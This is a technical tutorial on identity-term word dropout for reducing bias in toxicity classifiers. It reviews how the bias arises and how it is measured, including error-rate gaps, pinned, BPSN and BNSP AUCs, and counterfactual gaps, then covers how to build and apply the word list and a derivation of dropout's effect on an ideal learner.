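# Word dropout on identity terms as a debiasing technique for text classifiers

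## Why classifiers react to identity words, and how the bias is measured

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive. Websites use these classifiers to remove abusive comments or to decide which comments a moderator should read first. The classifiers often give high scores to harmless comments that contain an identity term, a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". Identity dropout is meant to reduce this bias by hiding identity terms at random during training, so that the classifier has to score some texts from the remaining words. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard account of where the bias comes from, and researchers still test new hate speech models for it, as in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

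### How a classifier comes to treat "gay" as abuse

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters had labeled each comment as toxic or non-toxic, with toxic meaning so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make a reader leave the discussion. The team trained a convolutional neural network, a model that detects short sequences of words that help predict the label, to reproduce these ratings. At each training step, the network gives some comments a score between 0 and 1. The training program measures how far the scores are from the labels, then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The labels don't include the raters' reasons, so the network can reduce its error by using any pattern of words that correlates with toxicity, even one that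 has nothing to do with abuse.

Early classifiers trained on this data gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues looked for the cause in the word counts, using a hand-made list of 51 identity terms. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these two figures into the one that matters to the network, the chance that a comment is toxic given that it contains the word:

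$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}\approx\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

The 0.096 is the toxic share of the team's held-out test comments, and the calculation assumes that the training comments had about the same share. In the table below, the two middle columns are the published counts, and the last column is calculated from them in the same way. The counts are heavily rounded, so the results are rough.

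| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

If the only information a network had about a comment was that it contained "gay", the score that minimized the usual training error would be about 0.58, six times the best score with no information. The association is therefore accurate for the training data, but it causes errors when the network applies it to a sentence whose other words are plainly harmless.

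A network of this type can in principle take those other words into account. Dixon and colleagues argue that it does not because it lacks an error signal. To learn that "gay" is harmless in a self-description, the network would have to score many such sentences too high during training and be corrected each time, but the data contained few of them. Comment length makes the problem worse, because toxic comments tend to be short and a short comment contains little besides the identity term for the network to use. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later found that the bias was stronger in comments of under 100 characters (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019).

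The Jigsaw team also tested this explanation by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, to the training data. They chose the passages so that texts containing the worst-affected terms were toxic about as often as other texts of similar length. For a control model, they added 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead, and they trained each version ten times. The spread of false positive rates across identity terms was 29% smaller in the balanced model than in the original, and 5% larger in the control. This is good evidence that the skewed counts cause much of the bias. They may not cause all of it, since much of the spread remained, and Borkan and colleagues also name raters' prejudices and how comments are selected for labelling as possible sources.

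The skew varies from one collection to another, so a developer has to count the terms in the data at hand. Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from online forums, of which 8% were toxic. The toxic share was 28% among comments that mentioned homosexuality, 21% among those that mentioned transgender people, and 23% among those that mentioned heterosexuality. Heterosexuality shows no such excess in the Wikipedia counts.

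The harm from this bias depends on how a website uses the classifier's scores. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that deletes every comment above a certain score, which makes it hard to discuss any topic where the word "gay" would naturally come up. If the site instead used the scores to decide which comments moderators check first before publication, comments containing "gay" might appear sooner, which would put all other comments at a disadvantage.

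### Where identity dropout comes from

Researchers were hiding words at random before anyone used the method against bias. In *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) classified a text by averaging its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network), leaving a random selection of words out of the average each time. Their published code drops 30% of words by default, with a warning that this may be too much for some tasks. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) did the same with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and dropped half the words of short film reviews and three quarters of the words of newsgroup emails. Both groups aimed to keep a network from fitting its training texts too closely. Identity dropout hides only words on a list of identity terms,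 as in *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection* (Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin, 2020). Each time the network reads a training text, the program makes a new random draw and replaces each identity term, with probability p (the dropout rate), with a placeholder such as the token for unknown words. The text's label stays the same. With p = 0 this is ordinary training, and with p = 1 the network never sees a listed term during training. Full removal also takes the terms out of the texts that the finished classifier scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) call this "blindness" when every term is replaced with one shared token.

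Word dropout is easily confused with ordinary dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network (some of the numbers passing through it). Dai and Le used both together on the newsgroup emails, dropping 75% of the words and 70% of the embedding dimensions. When a program drops dimensions, a word loses some of the numbers that represent it, and the network can often still recognise it from the rest, whereas word dropout removes the whole word. Ordinary dropout also treats "gay" no differently from "table", so it may make a network more robust in general but puts no special pressure on the identity terms.

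### Error rates at a threshold

To turn a score into a decision, a website picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. The simplest measures of bias count the mistakes that follow, separately for each subgroup, meaning the texts that mention a given identity. For a subgroup g, let FP be the number of harmless texts that the classifier flags, TN the harmless texts it lets through, FN the toxic texts it misses and TP the toxic texts it catches. Then

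$$\text{FPR}_g=\frac{FP_g}{FP_g+TN_g},\qquad \text{FNR}_g=\frac{FN_g}{FN_g+TP_g}$$

are the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The true negative rate (TNR) is 1 − FPR and the true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FNR. Researchers usually find the subgroup by searching for the identity term. Borkan and colleagues asked human raters instead which identities a comment refers to, and so also caught phrases like "same-sex marriage", which a word search can miss.

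There are two common ways of summing up the differences between subgroups. Dixon and colleagues add up the distances between each term's rate and the overall rate, $\sum_t |\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t|$, and do the same for false negatives. Garg and colleagues take the average difference over all pairs of identity terms. With k terms,

$$\text{TNR gap}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b}\left|\text{TNR}_a-\text{TNR}_b\right|$$

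and the TPR gap has the same form. Suppose that a classifier lets through 95% of harmless comments with "Christian", 90% of those with "woman" and 70% of those with "gay". The three differences are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.20, and the gap is about 0.17. A second classifier that lets through only 70% for every term has a gap of zero, though no group is better off and two are worse off. A gap is therefore of little use without the rates it was made from.

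All these figures also depend on the threshold. Garg and colleagues set it at 0.5, while Dixon and colleagues set it for each model at the point where false positives and false negatives are equally frequent on ordinary comments. So two studies can report quite different rates for very similar classifiers.

### Measures based on ranking

A measure that needs no threshold is the AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a set N of harmless texts, a set P of toxic texts and a classifier f,

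$$\text{AUC}(N,P)=\frac{1}{|N|\,|P|}\sum_{x\in N}\sum_{y\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)<f(y)\right]$$

with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every toxic text outranks every harmless one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

Computing the AUC separately for each subgroup can miss the bias completely. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave higher scores to comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC was 0.93 within each group, because toxic comments still mostly outranked harmless ones from the same group. It was 0.79 for the three groups combined, because some harmless comments with "short" outranked toxic comments with "tall".

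Their solution was pinned AUC. For each subgroup, they computed the AUC on a test set drawn half from that subgroup and half from the comments as a whole. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), largely the same team, showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that the measure changes with the proportion of toxic texts in the test set even when the classifier stays the same. They started with template sentences, half of which were toxic for each identity term, and randomly deleted half of the non-toxic sentences containing "gay". The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made the classifier look less biased although it had not changed.

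The reason becomes clear once one takes the measure apart. Write $D^-$ and $D^+$ for the harmless and toxic texts of the background, and $D_g^-$ and $D_g^+$ for those of the subgroup. Then

$$\text{pinned AUC}_g=w_1\,\text{AUC}(D^-,D^+)+w_2\,\text{AUC}(D_g^-,D_g^+)+w_3\,\text{AUC}(D^-,D_g^+)+w_4\,\text{AUC}(D_g^-,D^+)$$

where each weight is the share of all harmless–toxic pairs that are of that kind. In a balanced set each weight is a quarter. The last term is the one that registers harmless texts about the group outranking real abuse, and the deletion cut its weight from 25% to about 17%. Equal proportions are easy to arrange with templates, but real comments almost never have them.

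Borkan and colleagues therefore report three of the four terms separately:

$$\text{Subgroup AUC}=\text{AUC}(D_g^-,D_g^+)$$
$$\text{BPSN AUC}=\text{AUC}(D_g^-,D^+)$$
$$\text{BNSP AUC}=\text{AUC}(D^-,D_g^+)$$

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic. It is low when harmless texts about the group score higher than toxic texts about other things, which is the error in "I am a gay man". BNSP, "background negative, subgroup positive", is low when toxic texts about the group score lower than harmless texts about other things, so abuse of the group is likely to be missed. All three metrics rely on the labels being correct, which the team says is not true in every use.

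Their own results show that subgroup AUC alone can miss bias. They tested the original version of Perspective API, Jigsaw's public comment-scoring service, on the template sentences. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which is worse than chance. The classifier separated abusive sentences containing the word from harmless ones very well, but more often than not it scored the harmless ones as more toxic than abusive sentences without the word.

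### A worked example

An overall AUC can hide a failure of this size because comments about any one group are few. Take an invented test set of 1,020 comments, 40 of which mention the group in question:

| Comments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, group not mentioned | 900 | 0.1 |
| Toxic, group not mentioned | 40 | 0.6 |
| Toxic, group not mentioned | 40 | 0.9 |
| Harmless, group mentioned | 16 | 0.7 |
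| Harmless, group mentioned | 4 | 0.2 |
| Toxic, group mentioned | 20 | 0.8 |

The 920 harmless and 100 toxic comments form 92,000 pairs. Of these, 640 are in the wrong order, because 16 harmless comments score 0.7 and 40 toxic ones score 0.6. The overall AUC is therefore 1 − 640/92,000, or 0.993. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. But the BPSN AUC compares only the 20 harmless comments about the group with the 80 toxic comments that are not about it. The same 640 pairs are wrong out of 1,600, so the BPSN AUC is 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 16 of the 20 harmless comments about the group, a false positive rate of 80%, and none of the other 900 harmless comments.

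Suppose someone retrains the classifier and the only change is that the 40 toxic comments at 0.6 move up to 0.75. Every toxic comment now outranks every harmless one, so the BPSN AUC rises from 0.60 to 1 and the overall AUC is also 1. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The 16 harmless comments still score 0.7, so a website that keeps its threshold at 0.5 still flags all of them. The improvement is real, because a threshold of 0.72 would now separate the two classes perfectly, but nobody benefits until the website moves its threshold. A website can also cut false positives by raising its threshold, with no change in any AUC, though it will usually miss more abuse.

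Something similar happened with Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared its first version with a later one that had extra harmless training data for the affected terms. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84. They also computed a further measure, the negative average equality gap, which compares harmless texts only with other harmless texts:

$$\text{Negative AEG}_g=\tfrac12-P\left(f(x)>f(y)\right),\qquad x\in D^-,\; y\in D_g^-$$

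The measure is zero if harmless texts about the group and harmless background texts tend to score equally high, and 0.5 if the texts about the group always score higher. For "gay" it barely changed, from 0.48 in the earlier version of the classifier to 0.47 in the later one, so a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless background sentence about 97 times in 100. The later version had mostly stopped ranking such sentences above real abuse, but it still scored them higher than other harmless sentences, and a website with a low threshold could still flag them. According to the paper, good values on threshold-free measures do not mean that every threshold works equally well. Judging a debiasing method for a working filter therefore requires the false positive rates at that filter's threshold as well as the AUCs.

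### One number for many groups

Three AUCs for each of nine or ten groups make a long table, and researchers often reduce it with a generalized mean. If $m_s$ is one kind of AUC, say BPSN, for subgroup s, and there are N subgroups, then

$$M_p(m)=\left(\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With an exponent p of 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and the further p goes below zero, the closer the result comes to the worst subgroup's value. This p is unrelated to the dropout rate. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) use −5 in *HateXplain* and attribute both the measure and the exponent to a competition that Google's Conversation AI team ran on Kaggle. The grading script for that competition in OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench, *grade.py*, uses the same exponent.

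If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has the 0.60 of the worked example, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the generalized mean is 0.83. The weak group lowers the generalized mean much more than the average, but the generalized mean is still far above 0.60. Mathew and colleagues saw a similar gap in their own data. Their best model had a generalized mean of about 0.8 for the subgroup AUC, while the value for posts about Asians was around 0.7.

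The name GMB-AUC, for "generalized mean of bias AUCs", covers several different scores. Mathew and colleagues report three, one for each kind of AUC. The final score in the Kaggle competition was the average of the overall AUC and the three generalized means. This dilutes a bad result further. If the overall AUC is 0.99 and the other two means are 0.95, the 0.83 above becomes a final score of 0.93. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) averages only the subgroup AUCs, so its score is unaffected by the error in "I am a gay man" if the classifier ranks comments correctly within the group. Zueva and colleagues report a GMB-AUC without a formula or an exponent, and they credit it to the paper by Borkan and colleagues, which does not define a generalized mean. GMB-AUC values from different papers are best compared only when the formulas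 match.

### Swapping one identity for another

The measures so far compare different texts with each other, and texts about Muslims differ from texts about Christians in more than one word. Garg and colleagues keep the text fixed and change the identity term. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. For a text x, let Φ(x) be the set of versions in which another identity term from the list replaces the original one. The counterfactual token fairness gap, or CTF gap, of the text is the average change in score:

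$$\text{CTF gap}(x)=\frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\left|f(x)-f(x')\right|$$

The baseline gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" lowered the score to 0.02 with "straight", 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". The sentence's gap is the average of these four differences, (0.96 + 0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94)/4 = 0.78. A classifier's gap is the average over all test texts in which an identity word can be swapped. On short harmless comments from a real forum, the baseline's gap was 0.14.

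A small CTF gap doesn't guarantee that a classifier is good, since one that gave every text a score of 0.9 would have a gap of zero. It also doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because two identity terms may appear in different kinds of sentence, and a classifier that ignores the terms can still be right about one kind and wrong about the other. A classifier can also have equal error rates on real sentences and still change its score when someone swaps the term.

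In some texts, swapping the identity term should change the score. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not an insult. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier with a gap of zero must give both sentences the same score, so it either misses the insult or flags the harmless remark. Garg and colleagues expected to find most such pairs among toxic comments, where the insult may depend on which group is named. They therefore measured the gap separately on harmless and toxic comments and based their analysis on the harmless ones. They used only comments of at most ten tokens, because short comments are more likely to still make sense after a swap.

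## Building the word list and hiding the words

Zueva and colleagues describe their identity dropout in two sentences, which give a dropout rate of 0.5 and the unknown-word token as the placeholder. A developer who wants to repeat this has many more decisions to make, and one invented, harmless comment can show what each of them changes:

> Two gay African Americans and their gay boss ordered black coffee.

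In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
once, before training:
    L = identity terms in all their forms, longest first
    for each training text:
        mentions[text] = whole-word matches of L in text

each time the network reads a training text:
    hidden = []
    for m in mentions[text]:
        if random() < p: add m to hidden
    x = text with one placeholder for each mention in hidden
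    train the network on tokenize(x) and the unchanged label

in validation, testing and use:
    score tokenize(text), with nothing hidden
```

### Which words to list

Most lists in this field are short and hand-made. Dixon and colleagues used 51 terms, and Garg and colleagues used 50 of them, 47 single words and three two-word terms. Such a list can miss most of the identity words that affect a classifier's scores. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead started with the words that most influenced a classifier's scores. The classifier was a version of BERT, a network first trained on large amounts of general text, that was then trained to detect toxicity in Wikipedia comments. For each of the 36,148 test comments that it rated toxic, the team used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides the score among the words of the text. They then averaged each word's share over all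 its occurrences and kept the 400 words with the highest averages.

The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted these 400 words by the nine categories that the UK Equality Act protects, such as race, religion and disability. It put 93 of them in a protected category. Two experts found 72 and 66, and crowdworkers found 108. A standard 51-word list contained only 9. The model's labels agreed less with the experts' labels (a kappa of 0.67 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than the experts' labels agreed with each other (0.81), so a person should still check the result. Some of the words it labeled aren't identity terms. For example, it assigned "headscarf" to religion, but the word is only a proxy, meaning that it occurs with an identity often enough to carry the same signal. The team's prompts also don't separate slurs from neutral names. It's usually better to leave slurs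 off the list, because a slur is itself evidence of abuse.

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, chose words by attention, the weight that a network gives each token when it combines the tokens into a representation of the whole text. Their classifiers sorted texts by topic or sentiment, and they wanted them to rely less on a few keywords. They first trained an ordinary classifier and then scored each token t by

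$$s(t)=\sum_{x}\frac{1}{n_{t,x}}\sum_{i:\,x_i=t}\frac{a_i}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention on position i of text x and $n_{t,x}$ is the number of times the token occurs there. They kept ten keywords per class, which would make 20 for a toxicity classifier. Because the formula adds up over texts, it favors common words, whereas the average in NLPGuard also lets rare words rank high. Moon and colleagues compared attention with TF-IDF, a word-count score that is high for words typical of one class. On product reviews, TF-IDF picked out words like "305" and "forerunner", and attention picked out "watch" and "chips". Training the network to guess hidden keywords raised its AUC for recognizing reviews from unfamiliar product classes from 80.6% to 83.3% with the attention list, but only to 81.3% with the TF-IDF list. Random keywords made no difference.

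An easier way to find candidates is to fit a linear classifier to word counts and take the words with the largest weights. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used this method to select 25 group words from posts on Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Only 10 of the 25 were among the top words in sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, so a list made for one collection may fit another badly.

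All these methods find words that the classifier already uses, and NLPGuard examines only texts rated toxic, so it could easily miss a term that lowers the score, as "straight" did in Garg and colleagues' example. A lexicon can fill such gaps. The largest, TIDAL, has 15,123 English entries. Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled it in *TIDE* from United Nations population tables, lists of religions and ethnic groups, and glossaries by LGBTQ organizations, and language experts added inflected forms and common misspellings. Its coverage is narrower than its size suggests, since about 91% of the entries concern race, nationality or ethnicity, only 355 concern religion, and none concern age or disability. Two thirds of the entries are combinations with a word for a person, such as "trans folks", which a program searching for "trans" would find anyway. TIDAL's notes on whether a term can be pejorative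 and whether it also has a meaning unrelated to identity are more useful.

Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, expanded a word list automatically. They started with ten pairs such as "man" and "woman", found the ten words with the embeddings most similar to each word's, and kept a new pair if its two words shared enough neighbors. Their examples include "father" and "mother", but also "boy" and "person". An earlier version, based on analogies, failed at "person" and returned words like "each", "whether" and "every".

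People can also put the wrong words on a list. The Russian list of Zueva and colleagues has 214 entries, sorted by type of hate speech. It includes "gay", "Jew" and "woman", but also "admin", "mother", "cow", "IP" and a verb for coming after somebody. Zueva and colleagues call the entries "protected identities and related words". Hiding "admin" only removes some context. Hiding the verb is more serious, because the labels in their data count threats as abuse, along with mentions of family members. If the program hides the verb in a threat, the network is trained on a comment labeled "toxic" whose remaining text may not explain the label. Comments in this collection average 26 characters, so there is often little other context. The broad list also makes the experiment harder to interpret, since any change in the scores could come from words that name no group.

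*[Re] Badder Seeds* (Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) re-examines earlier work, which claims that the word lists researchers use to measure bias can be biased themselves and need a thorough check before use. If the same list is used both to hide words and to test the classifier, the test can't reveal that a word is missing from the list. Garg and colleagues kept 12 of their 47 single words out of training for this reason. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem with a training method that needs no list, though Greco and colleagues object that its users can't choose which categories to protect.

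A sensible way to build the word list for identity dropout is to take candidates from the classifier's attributions, then add their other forms and the names of comparable groups from a lexicon, and then have people remove slurs and general vocabulary. One round may not be enough. After Greco and colleagues deleted the 93 words from the training data and retrained, the new top 400 still contained 40 protected words, 19 of which were not among the 93.

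### Finding the words in a text

A string search will find "Indian" in "Indiana" and "Asian" in "Caucasian". Klu and Sethi compared several ways of matching TIDAL's terms on forum comments in which human raters had marked the identities. The table gives wrong matches first, then misses.

| What counts as a match | Race, nationality, ethnicity | Religion | Sexuality and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of letters | 24,665 / 10 | 424 / 1,572 | 15,657 / 34 |
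| Whole words, all listed forms | 4,523 / 27 | 206 / 804 | 2,511 / 125 |
| Dictionary form of the word | 4,079 / 32 | 197 / 1,298 | 2,270 / 103 |
| Dictionary form, if it describes a person | 2,764 / 586 | 164 / 1,571 | 2,214 / 240 |

Matching whole words removes more than four fifths of the wrong matches for race and for sexuality, but adds about a hundred misses. Some of the remaining matches counted as wrong are probably correct, since Klu and Sethi noticed mistakes in the raters' labels.

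The method in the last row is meant to handle words with several senses. The program works out the grammar of the sentence and keeps a term only if it describes a person. In the example comment, it would keep both instances of "gay", which describe "Americans" and "boss", and drop "black", which describes "coffee". But the same rule would probably drop "gay" in "gay marriage", and dropping terms in this way may be why the misses for race, nationality and ethnicity rise from 32 to 586. The rule also fails when both senses refer to people, as with a word on the Russian list that literally means "Czech" but is also a derogatory name for a Chechen.

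In identity dropout, missing an identity term is usually worse than matching a word that isn't used as one. If the list matches "black" in "black coffee" and p is 0.5, the network still receives the word half the time, and the word matters little here. A missed identity term stays visible every time, so whole-word matching with all forms and no word-sense filter is a reasonable default, perhaps with exceptions for very common words like "white" or "old". The filter is more valuable with full removal, because a wrong match then always hides the word.

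A word list can miss inflected forms, even in English. One with only "African American" doesn't match "African Americans". In Russian, a noun can have around ten forms. The published extracts from Zueva and colleagues' list give dictionary forms, and their paper doesn't mention how the program finds the other forms.

The program should search for the longest terms first, so that it treats a term of several words as one mention. Suppose the list contains "African", "American" and "African American", with their plurals. If the program treats the last two words of "Two gay African Americans" as separate mentions, it makes a draw for each, and with p = 0.5 it hides exactly one of them half the time. The network then receives "Two gay African" or "Two gay Americans", each with a different identity from the original. Garg and colleagues' version of full removal replaced only single words, so they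 used their three two-word terms only for evaluation.

A similar error can happen inside a word. Most current networks take subword pieces as input, and a tokenizer might split "Americans" into "american" and "s". If the program compares the list with the pieces, it may miss the word. If it finds the word but makes a separate random draw for each piece, it can hide the "s" and leave "american". The program has to hide all the pieces or none, and the easiest way to guarantee this is to replace the word in the raw text before tokenizing, as in the pseudocode above.

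### What to put in place of a hidden word

The table shows the example comment with all three mentions hidden. Each word in capitals stands for one special token.

| Replacement | What the network reads |
|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | Two UNKNOWN UNKNOWN and their UNKNOWN boss ordered black coffee. |
| Mask token | Two BLANK BLANK and their BLANK boss ordered black coffee. |
| One shared identity token | Two IDENTITY IDENTITY and their IDENTITY boss ordered black coffee. |
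| One token per kind of group | Two ORIENTATION ETHNICITY and their ORIENTATION boss ordered black coffee. |
| Deletion | Two and their boss ordered black coffee. |

In a network with a vocabulary of whole words, the unknown-word token also replaces rare names and misspellings, so it doesn't prove that the writer mentioned a group. Zueva and colleagues used byte pair encoding, which builds rare words out of pieces. The unknown-word token should then hardly ever occur except where an identity term was hidden, so it marks those terms almost as clearly as a special identity token would. A mask token is different in networks like BERT, which are pre-trained to treat it as a blank to fill in. In a network without that kind of pre-training, it is simply a new token.

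Garg and colleagues compare their shared identity token to the common practice of replacing large numbers with one generic number token. The identity token indicates that a comment mentions an identity, but not which one. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest more specific tokens, with one for gender terms and another for the names of public figures.

Kennedy and colleagues deleted the listed words. Deletion avoids the need for a placeholder, but it joins words that were apart. This can produce sequences that people rarely write, such as "two and their boss", which matters for a convolutional network because it works on short sequences. A comment that consists only of the word "gay" becomes empty, so the program needs a rule for that case, such as leaving the comment unchanged.

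Greco and colleagues also tried replacing protected words with ordinary ones, either a word picked at random from the five with the nearest embeddings or a broader term from the dictionary WordNet. This keeps artificial tokens out of the text. But a word close to an identity term may well be another identity term, and they suspect that some of their replacements introduced new ones.

Using one placeholder per mention is safer than using one per word or word piece, whatever the placeholder is. If "African Americans" became two placeholders and "gay" became one, the network could still distinguish long terms from short ones.

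### One draw for each mention or for the whole comment

With p = 0.5, the program hides half of all mentions on average, whichever unit it draws for. The unit determines how often the network reads the comment with no identity term at all. If a comment has m mentions and the program makes an independent draw for each, it hides all of them with probability $p^m$. For the example comment:

| Unit of the draw | Number of draws | Both "gay" hidden | All three mentions hidden |
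|---|---|---|---|
| Each mention | 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Each different term | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Whole comment | 1 | 50% | 50% |

When dropout is drawn separately for each mention, at least one listed term stays in the input in seven readings out of eight. Hiding all three mentions half the time would require a dropout rate of about 0.79.

The middle row follows Gal and Ghahramani (2015), who applied it to all words in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their program could remove both occurrences of "the" from "the dog and the cat", but never just one. Wadhwa and colleagues also draw by term. For each training text, they sample a tenth of the terms on their list and replace every occurrence of those terms. Moon and colleagues draw independently for every keyword in the text, with p = 0.5. Zueva and colleagues don't specify their unit, but it can't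 have mattered much in comments of 26 characters, which rarely have room for several mentions.

It matters more in longer texts. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) criticizes earlier fairness methods for testing on short texts or texts with a single sensitive word, and gives an example that contains "She", "Christian" and "Church". The number of mentions also depends on the word list. Klu and Sethi told their raters not to mark pronouns or words like "church", which would leave only "Christian" in that example.

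If the network should read comments with every listed term hidden a fixed share of the time, one draw per comment is the right choice, because that share equals p. In the pseudocode, this means calling random() once before the loop and using the result for every mention. Drawing separately for each mention produces more versions of the same comment, eight in the example instead of two, but most of them still contain an identity term.

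### Fresh draws or a fixed copy

Choosing which words to hide anew in each pass over the data (epoch) eventually trains the network on a comment both with and without its identity term. Hiding the words once and saving the result is simpler, but a comment with a single mention then either loses it for the whole of training or never loses it. If each mention is hidden with probability p, the chance that it stays visible through E epochs is $(1-p)^E$. With p = 0.5, this is 12.5% for three epochs, the number Greco and colleagues used to train BERT, and 0.1% for ten.

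*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed and fresh masks in pre-training, where the network learns to guess randomly hidden words. Fresh masks scored slightly higher on answering questions (78.7 against 78.3) and sentiment (92.9 against 92.5), but slightly lower on judging whether one sentence follows from another (84.0 against 84.3). These differences are small, but the fixed version used ten differently masked copies of each text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a single fixed copy would perform.

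A third option is to keep the original text and add a masked copy, as Wadhwa and colleagues do, so that the network trains on both in every epoch. Moon and colleagues found that training on masked texts with the texts' usual labels worked less well than training the network to predict the hidden keywords. They tested performance on unfamiliar kinds of text, so their result doesn't settle whether masked copies reduce identity bias.

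### What happens in use, and how to check the program

After training, the developer stops hiding terms, so the classifier reads every comment in full, unlike in full removal. A developer could also score each comment several times with different random draws and average the scores, as Gal and Ghahramani did with their language models, but every extra draw requires more computation. Training with p = 1 and then leaving the terms visible in use is a combination to avoid, because the classifier then has to score words it never saw during its training on toxicity.

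Most mistakes in this procedure cause no error message. The network trains normally, and the only sign of a mistake is a disappointing result. A few tests on the example comment and the training data can catch these mistakes before training.

| Test | Correct result | Likely mistake otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Process the example 1,000 times with p = 0.5 and a draw per mention | All three mentions hidden about 125 times | About 250 means a draw per term, about 500 a draw per comment |
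| Set p = 0 | The same tokens as in ordinary training | The program changes the text in some other way |
| Set p = 1 and turn the tokens back into text | No listed term or part of one remains | Missing forms, or draws for separate pieces |
| Tokenize the placeholder | Exactly one token | The tokenizer splits it like an ordinary word |
| Compare two epochs with p = 0.5 | About half the comments with one mention differ | A saved copy, or the same random seed in each epoch |
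| Score a validation comment twice | The same score, with no placeholder in the input | Hiding is still switched on |

The first count varies by chance, but it should fall between roughly 105 and 145 in 95% of runs. Counting the matches for every term on the list is also useful, because a common term with no matches usually indicates a problem with spelling or capital letters. Reading fifty random matches of a word like "black" shows how often it refers to people in the data.

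## What random hiding changes in principle

A program that passes all these tests hides identity terms correctly, but the classifier may still score those terms as before. This happens with an ideal learner, which has unlimited training comments, enough capacity to give every different text its own score, and a training run that always finds the lowest possible error. For this learner, identity dropout at any rate below 1 does not change the score of a comment whose single identity term is visible. This result comes from a mathematical derivation, not from an experiment. It rests on research about learning from data with missing or corrupted values, most of which was not about bias.

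### The best score for a visible term

Take the comments with exactly one identity term t, and write c for the rest of the words, y for the label, f for the score and h for the placeholder. The program leaves the term visible with probability 1 − p and hides it with probability p, so the average loss on these comments is

$$L(f)=(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(c,t),y)\right]+p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(c,h),y)\right]$$

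Comments without an identity term add a further part that does not contain p. The random draw ignores the label, so the visible copies of a comment are toxic exactly as often as the comment itself. (This would fail if the program hid terms more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones.) Suppose that a share r of the comments with the text (c, t) are toxic. With the usual log loss, giving this text a score s contributes

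$$(1-p)\left[-r\log s-(1-r)\log(1-s)\right]$$

to the total, in proportion to how common the text is. The expression in brackets is lowest at s = r. Multiplying it by 1 − p makes the curve flatter but leaves its lowest point in the same place, so the best score is r whether p is 0, 0.5 or 0.99. At p = 1 the factor is zero, and the loss no longer depends on the score of the visible text at all.

The hidden version of the comment has a best score of its own:

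$$f^*(c,h)=\sum_t P(t\mid c)\,P(\text{toxic}\mid c,t)$$

When an identity term is hidden, an ideal learner gives the sentence the average score over all the terms that could have stood in that place, weighted by how often each one does. It can set this score independently of the score for the sentence with the term visible, so whatever it learns from "I am a [placeholder] man" has no effect on its score for "I am a gay man".

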